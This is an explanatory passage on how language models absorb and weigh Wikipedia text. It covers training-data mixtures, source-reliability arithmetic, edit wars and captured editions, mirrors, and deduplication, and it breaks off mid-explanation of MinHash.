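# How language models learn which sources to trust from Wikipedia and its copies

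## What it means for a language model to trust a source

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learned nearly everything it can state about the world, such as the date of a treaty or the population of a town, from documents during training. A good deal of that text comes from Wikipedia, both directly and through other websites that republish it. Wikipedia is a peculiar source to learn from because volunteers write it, almost anyone can change it, its articles range from excellent to poor, and its editors fight over contested subjects. A careful human reader makes allowances for this. It is much less clear whether a language model does, because developers do not normally give it a list of which documents to believe.

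### From web pages to a trained model

Training starts with a corpus, the collection of documents that developers want the model to learn from. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This first and by far largest stage is called pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents its models down to the individual data source, reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, compared with only 100 billion for midtraining, a second stage meant to sharpen particular skills.

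Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and trains the model further on a smaller set of texts, often example conversations that turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual aim as making the model match the distribution of those examples. The model is still trained to predict text, but on a much narrower range of it, so most of its information about treaties and towns comes from pretraining.

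Most of a pretraining corpus usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents from it. They filtered out spam, fragments and non-English pages, then removed repeated documents (deduplication), which left 9.7 billion. That web text makes up 76.1% of their final training data.

Wikipedia text gets into training data in two ways. Developers can download a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia as it stood on one date, and add it as a separate source. The Olmo 3 team used one from March 2023, stripped out the formatting codes and dropped every page of 25 words or fewer. Wikipedia text also arrives among scraped web pages. The builders of RefinedWeb, a web corpus, deliberately excluded wikipedia.org, but *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found Wikipedia text in it from copies on other sites.

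### How much weight Wikipedia gets

Developers can upsample some documents, which means showing them to the model more often than their natural share of the data would dictate. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives Wikipedia as its example of a source that people upsample because they regard it as high in quality.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that English Wikipedia contributed 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available for training GPT-3, or 0.6%, but 3% of the training examples. Training therefore covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text. GPT-3's developers accepted some overfitting (memorizing particular texts) in order to train on better material. Other early training mixtures were similar. Cheng and colleagues report that the Pile, a public corpus used to train several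 open models, includes its March 2020 snapshot of Wikipedia three times. When DeepMind's team tested mixtures for Gopher, it fixed Wikipedia's weight at 2% to ensure one full pass (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021). The mixture in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gave Wikipedia a higher weight, 4.8%.

Recent recipes look different. Besides Olmo 3's, the best-documented recipe is that of Soofi S, a German–English model from a publicly funded German consortium. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the recipe source by source.

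| Model | Year | Wikipedia's share of the training mix | Passes over Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3% | 3.4 |
| Gopher (mixture tests) | 2021 | 2% | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 4.8% | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 2025 | 0.04%, with Wikibooks | about 0.7 |
| Soofi S, main phase | 2026 | 0.22%, English only | 5 |
| Soofi S, second phase | 2026 | 0.32%, English only | 2 |

Wikipedia's share of training data has fallen sharply, mostly because the rest of the data grew. To make Wikipedia 3% of the 20 trillion tokens in Soofi S's main phase, the developers would have had to repeat it about 60 times, and the Olmo 3 team cite earlier work in which the benefit of repeating data fell quickly after a few repeats. Wikipedia's share was somewhat larger in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, whose recipe Droste and colleagues used as their reference, at 0.6% and later 1.3%.

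Olmo 3 does not follow the old rule of thumb of upsampling Wikipedia. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of both the text its developers had available and the text they used, so they did not upsample it in pretraining. They instead upsampled the best-rated web pages, up to seven times. In their published example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages on a topic and include each of the top 5% seven times.

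The "best-rated" pages were rated by a small classifier, which the team trained to distinguish ordinary web text from a mix of chatbot conversations and an internet forum's plain-language explanations. A page scores well if it resembles that mix. Nobody checked the pages' facts, so a clear page full of errors could presumably score well too.

The percentages in the table also understate how much Wikipedia a model absorbs, because they leave out scraped copies and synthetic text that other models wrote from Wikipedia articles. Olmo 3's midtraining includes 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model generated from Wikipedia passages, which is more than the 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in its pretraining. The Soofi S mixture draws on a synthetic dataset whose makers started from only 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles. In the main phase, the English part of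 that dataset gets 120 billion tokens, while all of English Wikipedia gets 50 billion. Errors in those 58,698 articles are therefore unusually likely to reach the model.

### What the leading laboratories do not disclose

No comparable table exists for the models that most people use. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of the major developers, companies are most opaque about training data and computing power. Droste and colleagues complain that most releases come with little more than a total token count. An outsider cannot look up how many times a leading model was trained on Wikipedia, which snapshot its developers used, or how they handled the copies.

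Lawmakers have tried to change this, so far with little success. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The European Commission's template for these summaries sets only a minimal baseline (*Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, 2025). Maynard, a blogger who turned the filings into a dataset, points out that providers report sizes in a few broad ranges, which limits what any one summary can reveal.

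Many public summaries of training data are missing or hard to find. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the data in the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 in 2025. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, later assessed 39 summaries and could not find 20 more. Its researchers found some of the existing summaries by accident, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash among the models with no summary that AIAL could find. OpenAI and Anthropic have published broad descriptions under a California disclosure law, but without detail on particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

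So the evidence on how training weights affect trust has to come from open models and from experiments on small ones.

### Three things called trust

The claim that a model trusts Wikipedia could mean three things. Suppose a Wikipedia article gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened.

The claim that a model trusts a source might be about internalisation, meaning how far the model treats a document's content as true when answering later questions. In this case, the article was in the training corpus, and the model now answers "1931" with no document in its prompt.

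Trust might also refer to how the model rates the source. If asked how reliable Wikipedia is on the history of engineering, the model will produce an assessment, but that assessment is also predicted text. The model could have learned it from what people write about Wikipedia's reputation, regardless of how often Wikipedia is right about bridges.

Trust might also refer to revision, meaning how far the model changes its answer when a source contradicts it. For example, a model that has given a different year could be shown a page that gives 1934 and asked again. A model that judges sources well will change its answer more if the page is from an engineering archive than if it is an anonymous forum post.

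These three kinds of trust need not agree. A model could call a tabloid unreliable, repeat a story it learned from that tabloid, and then abandon a correct answer because someone pasted a tabloid page into the prompt. An experiment on one kind is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

There is some direct evidence that memory and reading are separate processes inside a model. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and tested whether three small models could name a person, place or thing in the passage without seeing it. If a model could, they deleted the name so that the model had to answer from memory. If it could not, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. Simple classifiers given only the model's internal activity could then tell the two cases apart, scoring up to 0.96,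 where 1 is perfect. The wording of the passages contained some clues, but classifiers given only the text scored no better than about 0.67.

The models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, recalled only about half of the names. At least at that size, models do not necessarily internalise a name just because it appears in the corpus. The method distinguishes what a model remembers from what it takes from the prompt, but it cannot identify which training document a memory came from, which matters for any question about sources.

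### How much weight a source deserves

Probability theory provides a standard for judging whether a model's trust is good or bad. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before any evidence comes in, so the odds are 1 to 1, and two sources then disagree about it.

Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time says a claim is true. It would say this for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so its statement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 90/10, or 9. A second source, which is right 60% of the time, says the claim is false. It would say this for 40% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so its statement multiplies the odds by 40/60, or 2/3. Together, the two statements multiply the odds by 9 × 2/3 = 6. If the odds were even to begin with, they are now 6 to 1 in favour, and the claim is about 86% likely (6/7) to be true.

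The better source alone would have left the claim at 90%, and the weaker source's objection lowers that by only four percentage points, to 86%. A model that trusted both sources equally would end at 50%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each source then has a weight of log(r / (1 − r)), where r is its reliability, the share of its claims that are true. With natural logarithms, the 90% source has a weight of 2.20 and the 60% source has a weight of 0.41. The 90% source gets more than five times the weight even though it is right only one and a half times as often. A source that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions has a weight of zero.

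Calibrated trust means weighting each source according to its actual reliability, with the logarithm giving the exact weight. A model with calibrated ratings would score the two sources at about 90% and 60%. With calibrated revision, it would be about 86% confident after reading both. With calibrated internalisation, it would finish training more confident of what the better source said, by the right margin.

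The example depends on three conditions that rarely hold exactly. First, few claims start at even odds. If this one had started at odds of 1 to 9, the same two statements would leave it at 6 to 9, or 40%. Second, reliability varies by subject, so a source may be right 90% of the time on football and 60% on politics. Third, the arithmetic assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. If six independent sources, each right 60% of the time, disputed the claim, they would outweigh the 90% source and lower the claim's probability to 44%. If five of them had copied the sixth, the six should count as one, and the probability would return to 86%. Such copying is a practical problem for a model whose corpus contains Wikipedia many times over.

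### Why the training objective has no term for truth

Pretraining does not aim at calibrated trust, or at truth. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, …, the quantity that training minimises, the loss, is the sum over all positions of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Chen and colleagues write the whole procedure as two nested problems. The inner one finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on a mixture of sources, each source i having a sampling weight kᵢ. The outer one picks the weights that give the lowest loss on a separate set of test texts.

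Training takes no account of whether a text is true or its source reliable. If a Wikipedia article misprints the year of the bridge, training pushes the model towards the misprint just as strongly as it would have pushed it towards the right year, and five passes over the article repeat that push five times. The weight kᵢ, which is a little like a trust score, is set by the developers and covers a whole source, good articles and bad alike. The model isn't given this weight; it is only trained on some texts more often than others. The text may not even name its source unless the developers attach a label such as the web address.

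Accuracy can still affect training indirectly. The Olmo 3 team chose their data mixture by training many tiny models on different blends and comparing their results on a set of test tasks. Where those tasks have correct answers, a source with correct facts has an advantage. But the search operated on whole sources and topics, and its most visible effect on the web text was to favour science and software. Later in training, the team also rewarded correct answers directly, mostly in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check them more easily than it can check facts like the year a bridge opened.

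A model could still learn about reliability. One that can distinguish a physics textbook from a tabloid will predict both better, so the training objective rewards recognising the type of document. But predicting a tabloid well also means predicting its mistakes.

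## How Wikipedia's reliability varies by article, language and date

Weighting a source by its reliability only makes sense if that reliability is fairly steady, and Wikipedia's is not. Different groups of volunteers write the English article on helium, the English article on Gaza and a one-word page in the Yoruba edition. These pages receive very different amounts of scrutiny, and any of them could change at any time.

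Most of English Wikipedia is more like the helium article. In 2005 the journal *Nature* gave experts 42 pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. The experts found roughly four errors in the average Wikipedia article and three in the average *Britannica* article, with equal numbers of serious errors. *Britannica* disputed the method, and the comparison is now old. It also covered only science, where textbooks can settle most arguments. *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues, 2012) looked beyond science and reported that close to 99% of English articles grow through ordinary cooperation, with editors extending and correcting each other's text. The problems are concentrated in the remaining articles and in some of the other language editions.

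### The rules for contested subjects

Wikipedia's volunteers settle arguments over articles themselves, under rules they also wrote, because the site has no editor-in-chief. The central rule, the neutral point of view policy, requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". One companion rule bars original research, and another requires that readers be able to check every claim against a published source.

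Under Wikipedia's principle of due weight, a view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, which is why the article on the Earth does not mention modern flat-Earth belief. The amount of space doesn't depend on whether the view is popular with the public or correct. Someone who can prove a theory that nobody believes must first get the proof published and discussed elsewhere. An article that follows the rules perfectly is therefore about as accurate as the best published sources on its subject, and it repeats their mistakes.

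A separate guideline covers fringe theories. *Fringe theories*, a copy of it on the wiki CAPipedia, defines these as ideas that depart significantly from the mainstream view in their field. Editors may describe such an idea at length in its own article if they make clear how it relates to the majority view, but they may not give it undue weight in an article about the mainstream idea.

All of this depends on deciding which sources are reliable. Since 2018, editors of the English edition have kept a list of ratings for sources that come up repeatedly, on a page called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. The ratings are generally reliable, reliable only on some subjects, no consensus, generally unreliable, and deprecated, which means that editors should hardly ever use the source. They summarise past discussions and votes, and according to the page, context matters a great deal. The list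 is probably the nearest thing Wikipedia has to a table of source reliabilities, although it records editors' conclusions rather than measured error rates.

Editors' ratings of sources affect what an article states as fact. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) gives an example in which the *New York Times* calls something a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagrees. Editors once would have attributed each position to its newspaper. They now rate the *Times* as reliable and the *Post* as unreliable, so the article can state the *Times*'s description as fact.

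### How English Wikipedia hardened against fringe claims

That example is part of a long shift, which Steinsson traced through the opening sections of 63 English articles from 2001 to June 2020. The articles covered subjects that people associate with pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. Steinsson rated a stable version of each opening section from the end of every year on a five-step scale, and checked more often where the text was changing quickly.

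| Step | How the opening treats the fringe view |
|---|---|
| Fringe normalisation | As legitimate, with no criticism |
| Teach the controversy | As one side of a live dispute: some say X, others say Y |
| False balance | Stresses the critics' expertise, but lets supporters rebut them |
| Identification of the fringe view | Stresses that the critics are the overwhelming majority, with some space left for supporters |
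| Proactive fringe-busting | States as fact that the view is wrong and explains why |

The articles moved down the table over time, and none moved up. Newer articles tended to start near the bottom. The early article on homeopathy reported the views of both advocates and critics. By 2020, its first line described homeopathy as a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine.

The text of the neutrality policy can't explain much of this, because both styles were arguably compatible with it. Steinsson attributes it to the departure of editors on one side. Early disputes, including arbitration cases on climate change in 2005 and on pseudoscience in 2006, mostly went against editors who were friendlier to fringe views. Wikipedia banned some of these editors, and others lost heart and quit. Those who remained had more experience and more votes, and they wrote the guidelines on reliable sources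 (2005), fringe theories (2007) and medical sources (2008). In 2017 they voted to deprecate the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, and 38 more sources followed over the next four years. Earlier attempts to ban sources had failed while the editors who opposed them were still active.

To check whether this went beyond the 63 articles, Steinsson tracked editors who had voted in hotly contested referendums on fringe topics and found that those on the fringe-friendly side later left Wikipedia at a higher rate. The shift was well under way before Brexit and the 2016 American election, which counts against the explanation that those events changed editors' minds.

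The direction of the change seems well supported, but it is harder to say how much of it was a gain in accuracy. Steinsson chose the articles to be representative of the topic instead of drawing them at random, and the scale measures how an article treats a view, without a separate check of each fact. The "pro-fringe" camp also groups together editors sympathetic to pseudoscience, to conspiracy theories and to conservatism. The later text on homeopathy is plainly more accurate, whereas the same move down the scale on a disputed political label could be a gain in accuracy, a political victory, or some of both.

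The date of a Wikipedia text matters because a 2005 copy of an article on a fringe subject may well be much less critical of the subject than a 2020 copy with the same title and encyclopedic tone. The March 2023 snapshot used for Olmo 3 was taken after all the changes Steinsson studied, but older versions remain elsewhere on the web, and scrapers collect those too.

### How to measure an edit war

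When editors can't agree, they often revert each other's changes by restoring an earlier version of the article. An edit war is a run of such reverts back and forth. Counting reverts is a poor way to find edit wars, because editors also revert vandalism. *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues, 2011) found about 1,750 reverts in the text history of the peaceful article on Benjamin Franklin, but only about 1,040 for the Liancourt Rocks, islets that Korea and Japan both claim.

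They designed a score that ignores most vandalism. It uses only mutual reverts, where two editors have each reverted the other:

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

The sum runs over all such pairs. Nᵈ and Nʳ are the numbers of edits each person has made to the article. Because the sum uses the smaller number, a pair scores highly only if both are committed contributors. Vandals rarely make many edits before someone bans them. E is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts, so a war between large groups scores higher. The score leaves out the highest-scoring pair so that a feud between two people doesn't count as a war.

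Suppose three regulars with 500, 300 and 200 edits have all reverted each other, and the first has also traded reverts with a vandal who made 2 edits. The four pairs contribute 300, 200, 200 and 2. Dropping the top pair leaves 402, and multiplying by the four editors involved gives an M of 1,608. If one regular on another article has instead traded reverts with ten vandals, each with 2 edits, there are more pairs, but they add up to only 18 after one is dropped. With eleven editors involved, M is 198.

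Sumi and colleagues set the cut-off for a controversial article at a score of 1,000 on their measure, M. The cut-off isn't sharp. In random samples of 30 articles at different scores, they judged 60% to be truly controversial at around 1,000 and 97% at 5,600. Across five languages, an average of 95% of the 30 articles with the highest M scores were genuine controversies, compared with 89% when articles were ranked by the number of dispute tags editors had added and 61% when they were ranked by number of edits.

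By this measure, serious conflict is rare. Sumi and colleagues estimated that about 24,000 English articles were controversial in late 2009, less than 1% of the total. Using a January 2010 dump, Yasseri and colleagues found that about 12,000 of 3.2 million articles (0.4%) scored above the cut-off, and fewer than 100 scored above a million.

These counts are more than fifteen years old, and the share of articles that are disputed understates how often readers encounter a disputed article. *Contested Citations* (2025), a study of how scientific publications figure in Wikipedia disputes, describes a strong link between an article's popularity and how much controversy surrounds it. People look up abortion or the Arab–Israeli conflict far more often than the topic of an average article, and presumably ask chatbots about them more often too.

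The most disputed topics also differ by language. Religion, politics and places are contentious nearly everywhere, according to research summarised in *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024). But Yasseri and colleagues found football to be highly controversial only in the Spanish edition. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024), which covers 4.7 million reverts across 13 editions, singles out sex and sexuality as a contentious topic in the Czech edition. Some of the most disputed articles in one language have no counterpart in another, according to *Value production in a collaborative environment* (2012). A single rule such as "be careful with Wikipedia on politics" would miss much of this variation.

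### How edit wars end

In principle, if a change provokes an edit war, the article goes back to its previous state until editors reach a consensus on its talk page, where they discuss the article. Consensus usually means about two-thirds of the votes, provided the voters show some knowledge of the rules. If the article's regular editors can't agree, they can ask the wider community on a noticeboard. In the worst cases, they go to administrators or to the elected Arbitration Committee, which mostly judges editors' behaviour rather than content. Steinsson considers the result very stable.

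Yasseri and colleagues found that a few very active editors argued back and forth on the talk pages they studied, hardly ever changing their minds. Debates usually ended because outsiders stepped in, people were exhausted, or one group clearly outnumbered the other, and rarely on their merits. In many articles, the five most combative pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the conflict score.

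Yasseri and colleagues also tracked how M grew as editors changed each article. They sorted the controversial articles into those that reached a lasting consensus, those that alternated between edit wars and truces, and those where the edit war never stopped. Most belonged to the first or last group, and above an M of about a million, all were in the last. In a sample of 44 articles on solid concepts and facts, chosen to limit the effect of outside news, a new war broke out about every 1,300 edits. The researchers suggest that one cause may be new editors who dislike the settled text.

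The two accounts are compatible. Wikipedia's procedures are good at producing stable text, but stability is weak evidence of accuracy. An article can go undisputed because the facts are clear or because everyone who objected has left.

### What a snapshot leaves out

A human reader can find signs of a dispute, such as a notice at the top of the article, a "citation needed" tag, a long talk page or a history full of reverts. Very little of this normally reaches a language model.

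Wikipedia publishes its full revision history. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how Wikipedia regulates itself, starts from a dump of the French edition that contains every revision of every page. Developers who want training text normally use a much smaller dump with only the current version of each article. Even an article that has changed 10,000 times appears only as it stood when the dump was made. The timing hardly matters for most articles, but in a never-ending edit war it could decide which side's version the model learns.

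Developers who want encyclopedic prose generally leave out talk pages, which are separate from articles. The tools that convert Wikipedia's source code into plain text commonly delete dispute notices and "citation needed" tags, which are templates (short codes that the website expands into a visible box or label). They usually delete footnotes too, so a sentence backed by a medical review looks the same in the training text as a sentence with no source.

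Text extraction keeps attribution in the prose but drops footnotes. As Wikipedia's rules on fringe topics developed, some attribution moved from the prose to footnotes. A sentence from 2005 might have read "advocates of homeopathy say that it works", which identifies who is making the claim. The modern article states the scientific view outright and cites the evidence in a footnote. This is better for readers, who can click on the footnote, but a model trained on the extracted text gets a more accurate claim without its source.

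Developers could restore some of this information by labeling every article with its conflict score, M, which can be calculated from the edit history alone. The published recipes for Olmo 3 and Soofi S don't include this step.

### When a small group takes control

On English Wikipedia, the editors who prevailed on fringe topics mostly favoured mainstream science, but the rules don't guarantee this. Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules, and *Wikipedia in Wartime* recounts how a small group of editors took over its governance, dismantled the policies that supported neutrality and introduced far-right narratives and disinformation. Steinsson notes that the edition lent credence to anti-LGBT rhetoric and pseudohistory. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published an investigation that found the false material included Holocaust revisionism.

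Kharazian and colleagues (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed editors to find out why this happened in the Croatian edition and much less in the Serbian one, which is similar in size and age and written in a closely related language. They point to a combination of three conditions in the Croatian edition: it was an attractive target, its early leadership was not very open to newcomers, and it ran more on personal relationships than on formal procedure. Administrators could then block whoever objected. The small number of active editors probably made this easier. In 2014, fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month there.

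A captured edition can look healthy by the usual signs. Once the dissenters are gone, it may have few mutual reverts and so a low M. Its articles are fluent and cite sources that the administrators approve of. A model trained on a Croatian snapshot from those years could not have distinguished it from a well-run edition by its format. Other editions have had related problems. In 2021 the Foundation banned seven people over their conduct on Chinese Wikipedia, and in 2022 it banned 16 contributors in the Middle East and North Africa, including seven administrators of the Arabic edition, for conflict-of-interest editing.

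The English edition has far more editors, but a handful of them can still control its coverage of a specialised subject. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein accused a small group of editors of spending years pushing English articles towards a Polish nationalist account. The historians wrote that the articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews, and inflated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis.

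Some of the accused editors replied that the essay contained factual errors and took their edits out of context. The Arbitration Committee opened a case and, in May 2023, barred several editors from the topic. Klein objected that the committee had judged the editors' conduct but not the articles' content. The committee normally rules only on conduct, so its sanctions confirm problems with the editing but do not settle which historical claims were false.

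For about 15 years, until 2019, the English Wikipedia article on the Warsaw concentration camp contained a serious and clear error. It described gas chambers and some 200,000 victims, for which historians have found no good evidence. Any snapshot of English Wikipedia from that period would contain these claims.

Organised editing can be accurate and follow the rules. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) describes animal-welfare advocates who made 125 edits across 115 pages, adding sourced material to make animal welfare more prominent.

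### Small editions and empty pages

Many of the smaller editions have very little content. Wikipedia has active editions in more than 340 languages. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) cleaned every edition except English the way developers normally clean raw web pages. They removed text in the wrong script, then exact duplicates, then near-duplicates. This eliminated 29% of the documents, which were mostly short, and 12% of the characters.

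Removing exact duplicates eliminated almost 60% of the 33,819 documents in the Wikipedia edition in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. Many of the removed documents contained only the Yoruba word for "Reference". In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages about different municipalities had the same text.

Near-duplicates were far more common, and some of the worst-affected editions were among the largest. The filter discarded 80% of the 6.1 million documents in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, as well as 58% of the Vietnamese edition and 47% of the Swedish. Much of this duplication comes from bots that fill a template with a place name and a few figures. Text is also copied between languages. Most of the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was copied directly from the English one and left untranslated.

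This measures repetition rather than error, so a bot-made page on a Swedish lake may be entirely correct. Small editions can also be good. When the researchers sorted the editions into four quality tiers, 113 of the languages with the fewest resources were in the top tier, which suggests that people were maintaining them. But earlier research that they cite found more direct problems in some languages. Non-native speakers had apparently written much of the Yoruba and Twi editions, leaving out marks that change the meaning of words, and speakers of several Creole languages often could not understand sentences in their own Wikipedias.

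Tatariya and colleagues found that models trained on the cleaned text largely matched or beat those trained on the full text, with the biggest gains for the lowest-quality editions. The uncleaned editions may have had a wide influence, because developers have often used Wikipedia as the example of good writing when building automatic filters for web pages. If a language's Wikipedia is mostly templates, such a filter favors pages that resemble templates.

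### Contradictions and machine-written text

Even within the English edition, articles can contradict each other, because different people maintain them and a correction to one doesn't carry over to the others. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built a system that takes a statement from Wikipedia, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for related passages and assesses whether they conflict. With people checking its results, they estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it.

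When two statements contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so contradictions within Wikipedia give a rough idea of the errors that someone could find without consulting other sources. They don't reveal a mistake that appears only once or that every article repeats. Most of these contradictions don't come from edit wars. They can involve a date or figure that nobody ever argued about, and no dispute notice or conflict score would warn of them.

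Editors have also begun to write Wikipedia articles with language models. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) used automatic detectors set to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of ChatGPT. These flagged more than 5% of new English articles from August 2024. The flagged articles tended to be of lower quality, and some promoted a business or took one side of a controversy. Detectors miss some machine-written text and flag some human writing, and new articles are a tiny part of the encyclopedia, so this is weak evidence of the share of machine-written text in Wikipedia as a whole.

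In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors began allowing an article to be deleted without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that someone had pasted in a language model's output without reading it, such as references to works that do not exist. In November 2025, they adopted a guideline against using a language model to generate new articles from scratch. In March 2026, they extended it to generating or rewriting article text in general, with exceptions for copyediting and translation. Other language editions make their own rules, and the smallest have the fewest people to enforce them.

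Machine-written text makes it harder to tell whether two sources are independent. If a model learned a false date from an old copy of Wikipedia and someone uses that model to write a new article that repeats the date, the article looks like a second source even though the date came from Wikipedia.

### Claims of political slant

The most common political complaint about English Wikipedia is that it leans left. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site with Jimmy Wales and drafted its original neutrality policy, now rejects what it has become. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), Sanger argues that editors have restricted very few left-wing sources compared with right-wing ones. Editors do treat some left-wing outlets with caution, including Daily Kos and CounterPunch, but they restrict more right-wing ones. Wales attributes this to the quality of conservative media.

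The imbalance alone can't show who is right, because the ratings could be lopsided either because they are biased or because one side's outlets make more errors. To settle the question, people who had no part in the ratings would need to measure the outlets' error rates. Steinsson's history gives some support to both men. The editors who left complained of a liberal bias and a hostile atmosphere, and their departure made the source bans possible, but many of the positions that lost were false.

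Disagreement may also improve articles. Large statistical studies that Steinsson cites found that editors with opposing politics tend to produce moderate text when they work on the same article. Articles with few edits, or with like-minded editors, are more likely to keep the slant of whoever wrote them. If so, a famous and heavily disputed article may be more balanced than an obscure political one that nobody has challenged, and a high conflict score would not reliably indicate bias.

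Accusations also come from other directions, as the Croatian and Polish cases show, and sometimes from inside Wikipedia. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, describes how Wales publicly criticised the article "Gaza genocide" in November 2025 because its opening described the genocide as a fact, in Wikipedia's own voice. Wales called the article one of the worst he had seen in a long time and proposed an opening saying that various governments and legal bodies had either applied the term or rejected it. Editors who had spent a long time weighing the evidence were furious. One told Wales that a co-founder is "just an editor" and should argue the case like anyone else.

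On Steinsson's scale, Wales was asking for "teach the controversy". That treatment suits questions on which experts are truly divided, but not homeopathy, so the argument was really about how divided the experts were. Editors can't apply due weight without making that judgement. A model trained on a snapshot from before or after such a dispute sees whichever version stood at the time, stated as flatly as a settled fact such as the boiling point of helium.

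Wilmot reports that editors are under growing pressure, partly because chatbots repeat so much of what they write. The Trump administration has joined several authoritarian governments in attacking the site. According to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Elon Musk gave up on changing Wikipedia and built a replacement, the AI-generated Grokipedia.

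## Copies, old versions and altered versions of Wikipedia in web data

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its text, and thousands of websites do, often without updating their copies when editors correct the original. Most of these sites are mirrors, which repeat the text unchanged or nearly so. A few are forks, encyclopedias that start from Wikipedia's text and then change it. Web corpora include both kinds of copy, so a model can be trained on the same article many times, in versions years apart, from pages that never mention Wikipedia.

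### How Wikipedia gets past a block on wikipedia.org

The builders of RefinedWeb blocked wikipedia.org because they expected developers to combine their corpus with cleaner sources. The block works on web addresses, so it misses Wikipedia text hosted on other sites. Suppose an editor writes a paragraph about the Qing dynasty in 2017, and a mirror copies the whole article in 2018 and puts advertisements around it. Common Crawl's crawler, which collects its web pages, stores the copy under the mirror's address, which isn't on the blocklist. The crawler also stores a blog post that quotes four sentences of the paragraph but is otherwise original. When the crawler returns to the mirror in 2023, the corpus gains a second revision of the article or, if the mirror hasn't updated its copy, the 2017 text again in an archive dated 2023.

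*Wikipedia Text Reuse* (Alshomary, Völske and colleagues, 2018) searched a 10% sample of Common Crawl, about 591 million pages, for such copies and found them on 4,898 websites. In nearly every case, the copied text made up more than 90% of the page's main content, and nearly every site carried advertising. Only 6% of these pages contained the word "Wikipedia", so on the rest a model would have to recognise the source from the text alone.

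Their count of 1.6 million reused passages is easy to misread because it comes from only about 15,000 pages. A page about one Polish village presumably matches Wikipedia's formulaic articles on hundreds of others. The search also missed many cases, since its first stage found only about two-thirds of the known ones in a test. *TWikiL* (2022), which describes a dataset of Wikipedia links on Twitter, cites an earlier count by Ardi and Heidemann of 136,000 copied pages on 40 sites. Both counts are old and they differ greatly in scale, but both studies found that most of the copying sites were run for profit, which gives their owners little reason to keep copied articles up to date.

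Some contradictions within Wikipedia itself probably begin the same way, when editors reuse a passage in a second article. Alshomary and colleagues quote two nearly identical passages about children's teeth. In one article the first teeth typically arrive from around six months, and in the other they usually arrive at eight months.

### Why deduplication misses old revisions

Developers remove repeated documents because repetition wastes training time and makes a model memorise text, according to *FOLD* (2026), a paper on deduplicating very large collections. In principle, this should remove the Wikipedia mirrors.

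Exact deduplication uses a hash function to turn each document into a short code. Identical documents get identical codes, so the program can keep one and delete the rest. But a single extra comma changes the code, so this method misses a mirror's copy of a Wikipedia article if the text includes the mirror's own menu or footer.

Fuzzy deduplication looks for documents that are merely similar. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web corpus in many languages, uses a popular method called MinHash. It works like this:

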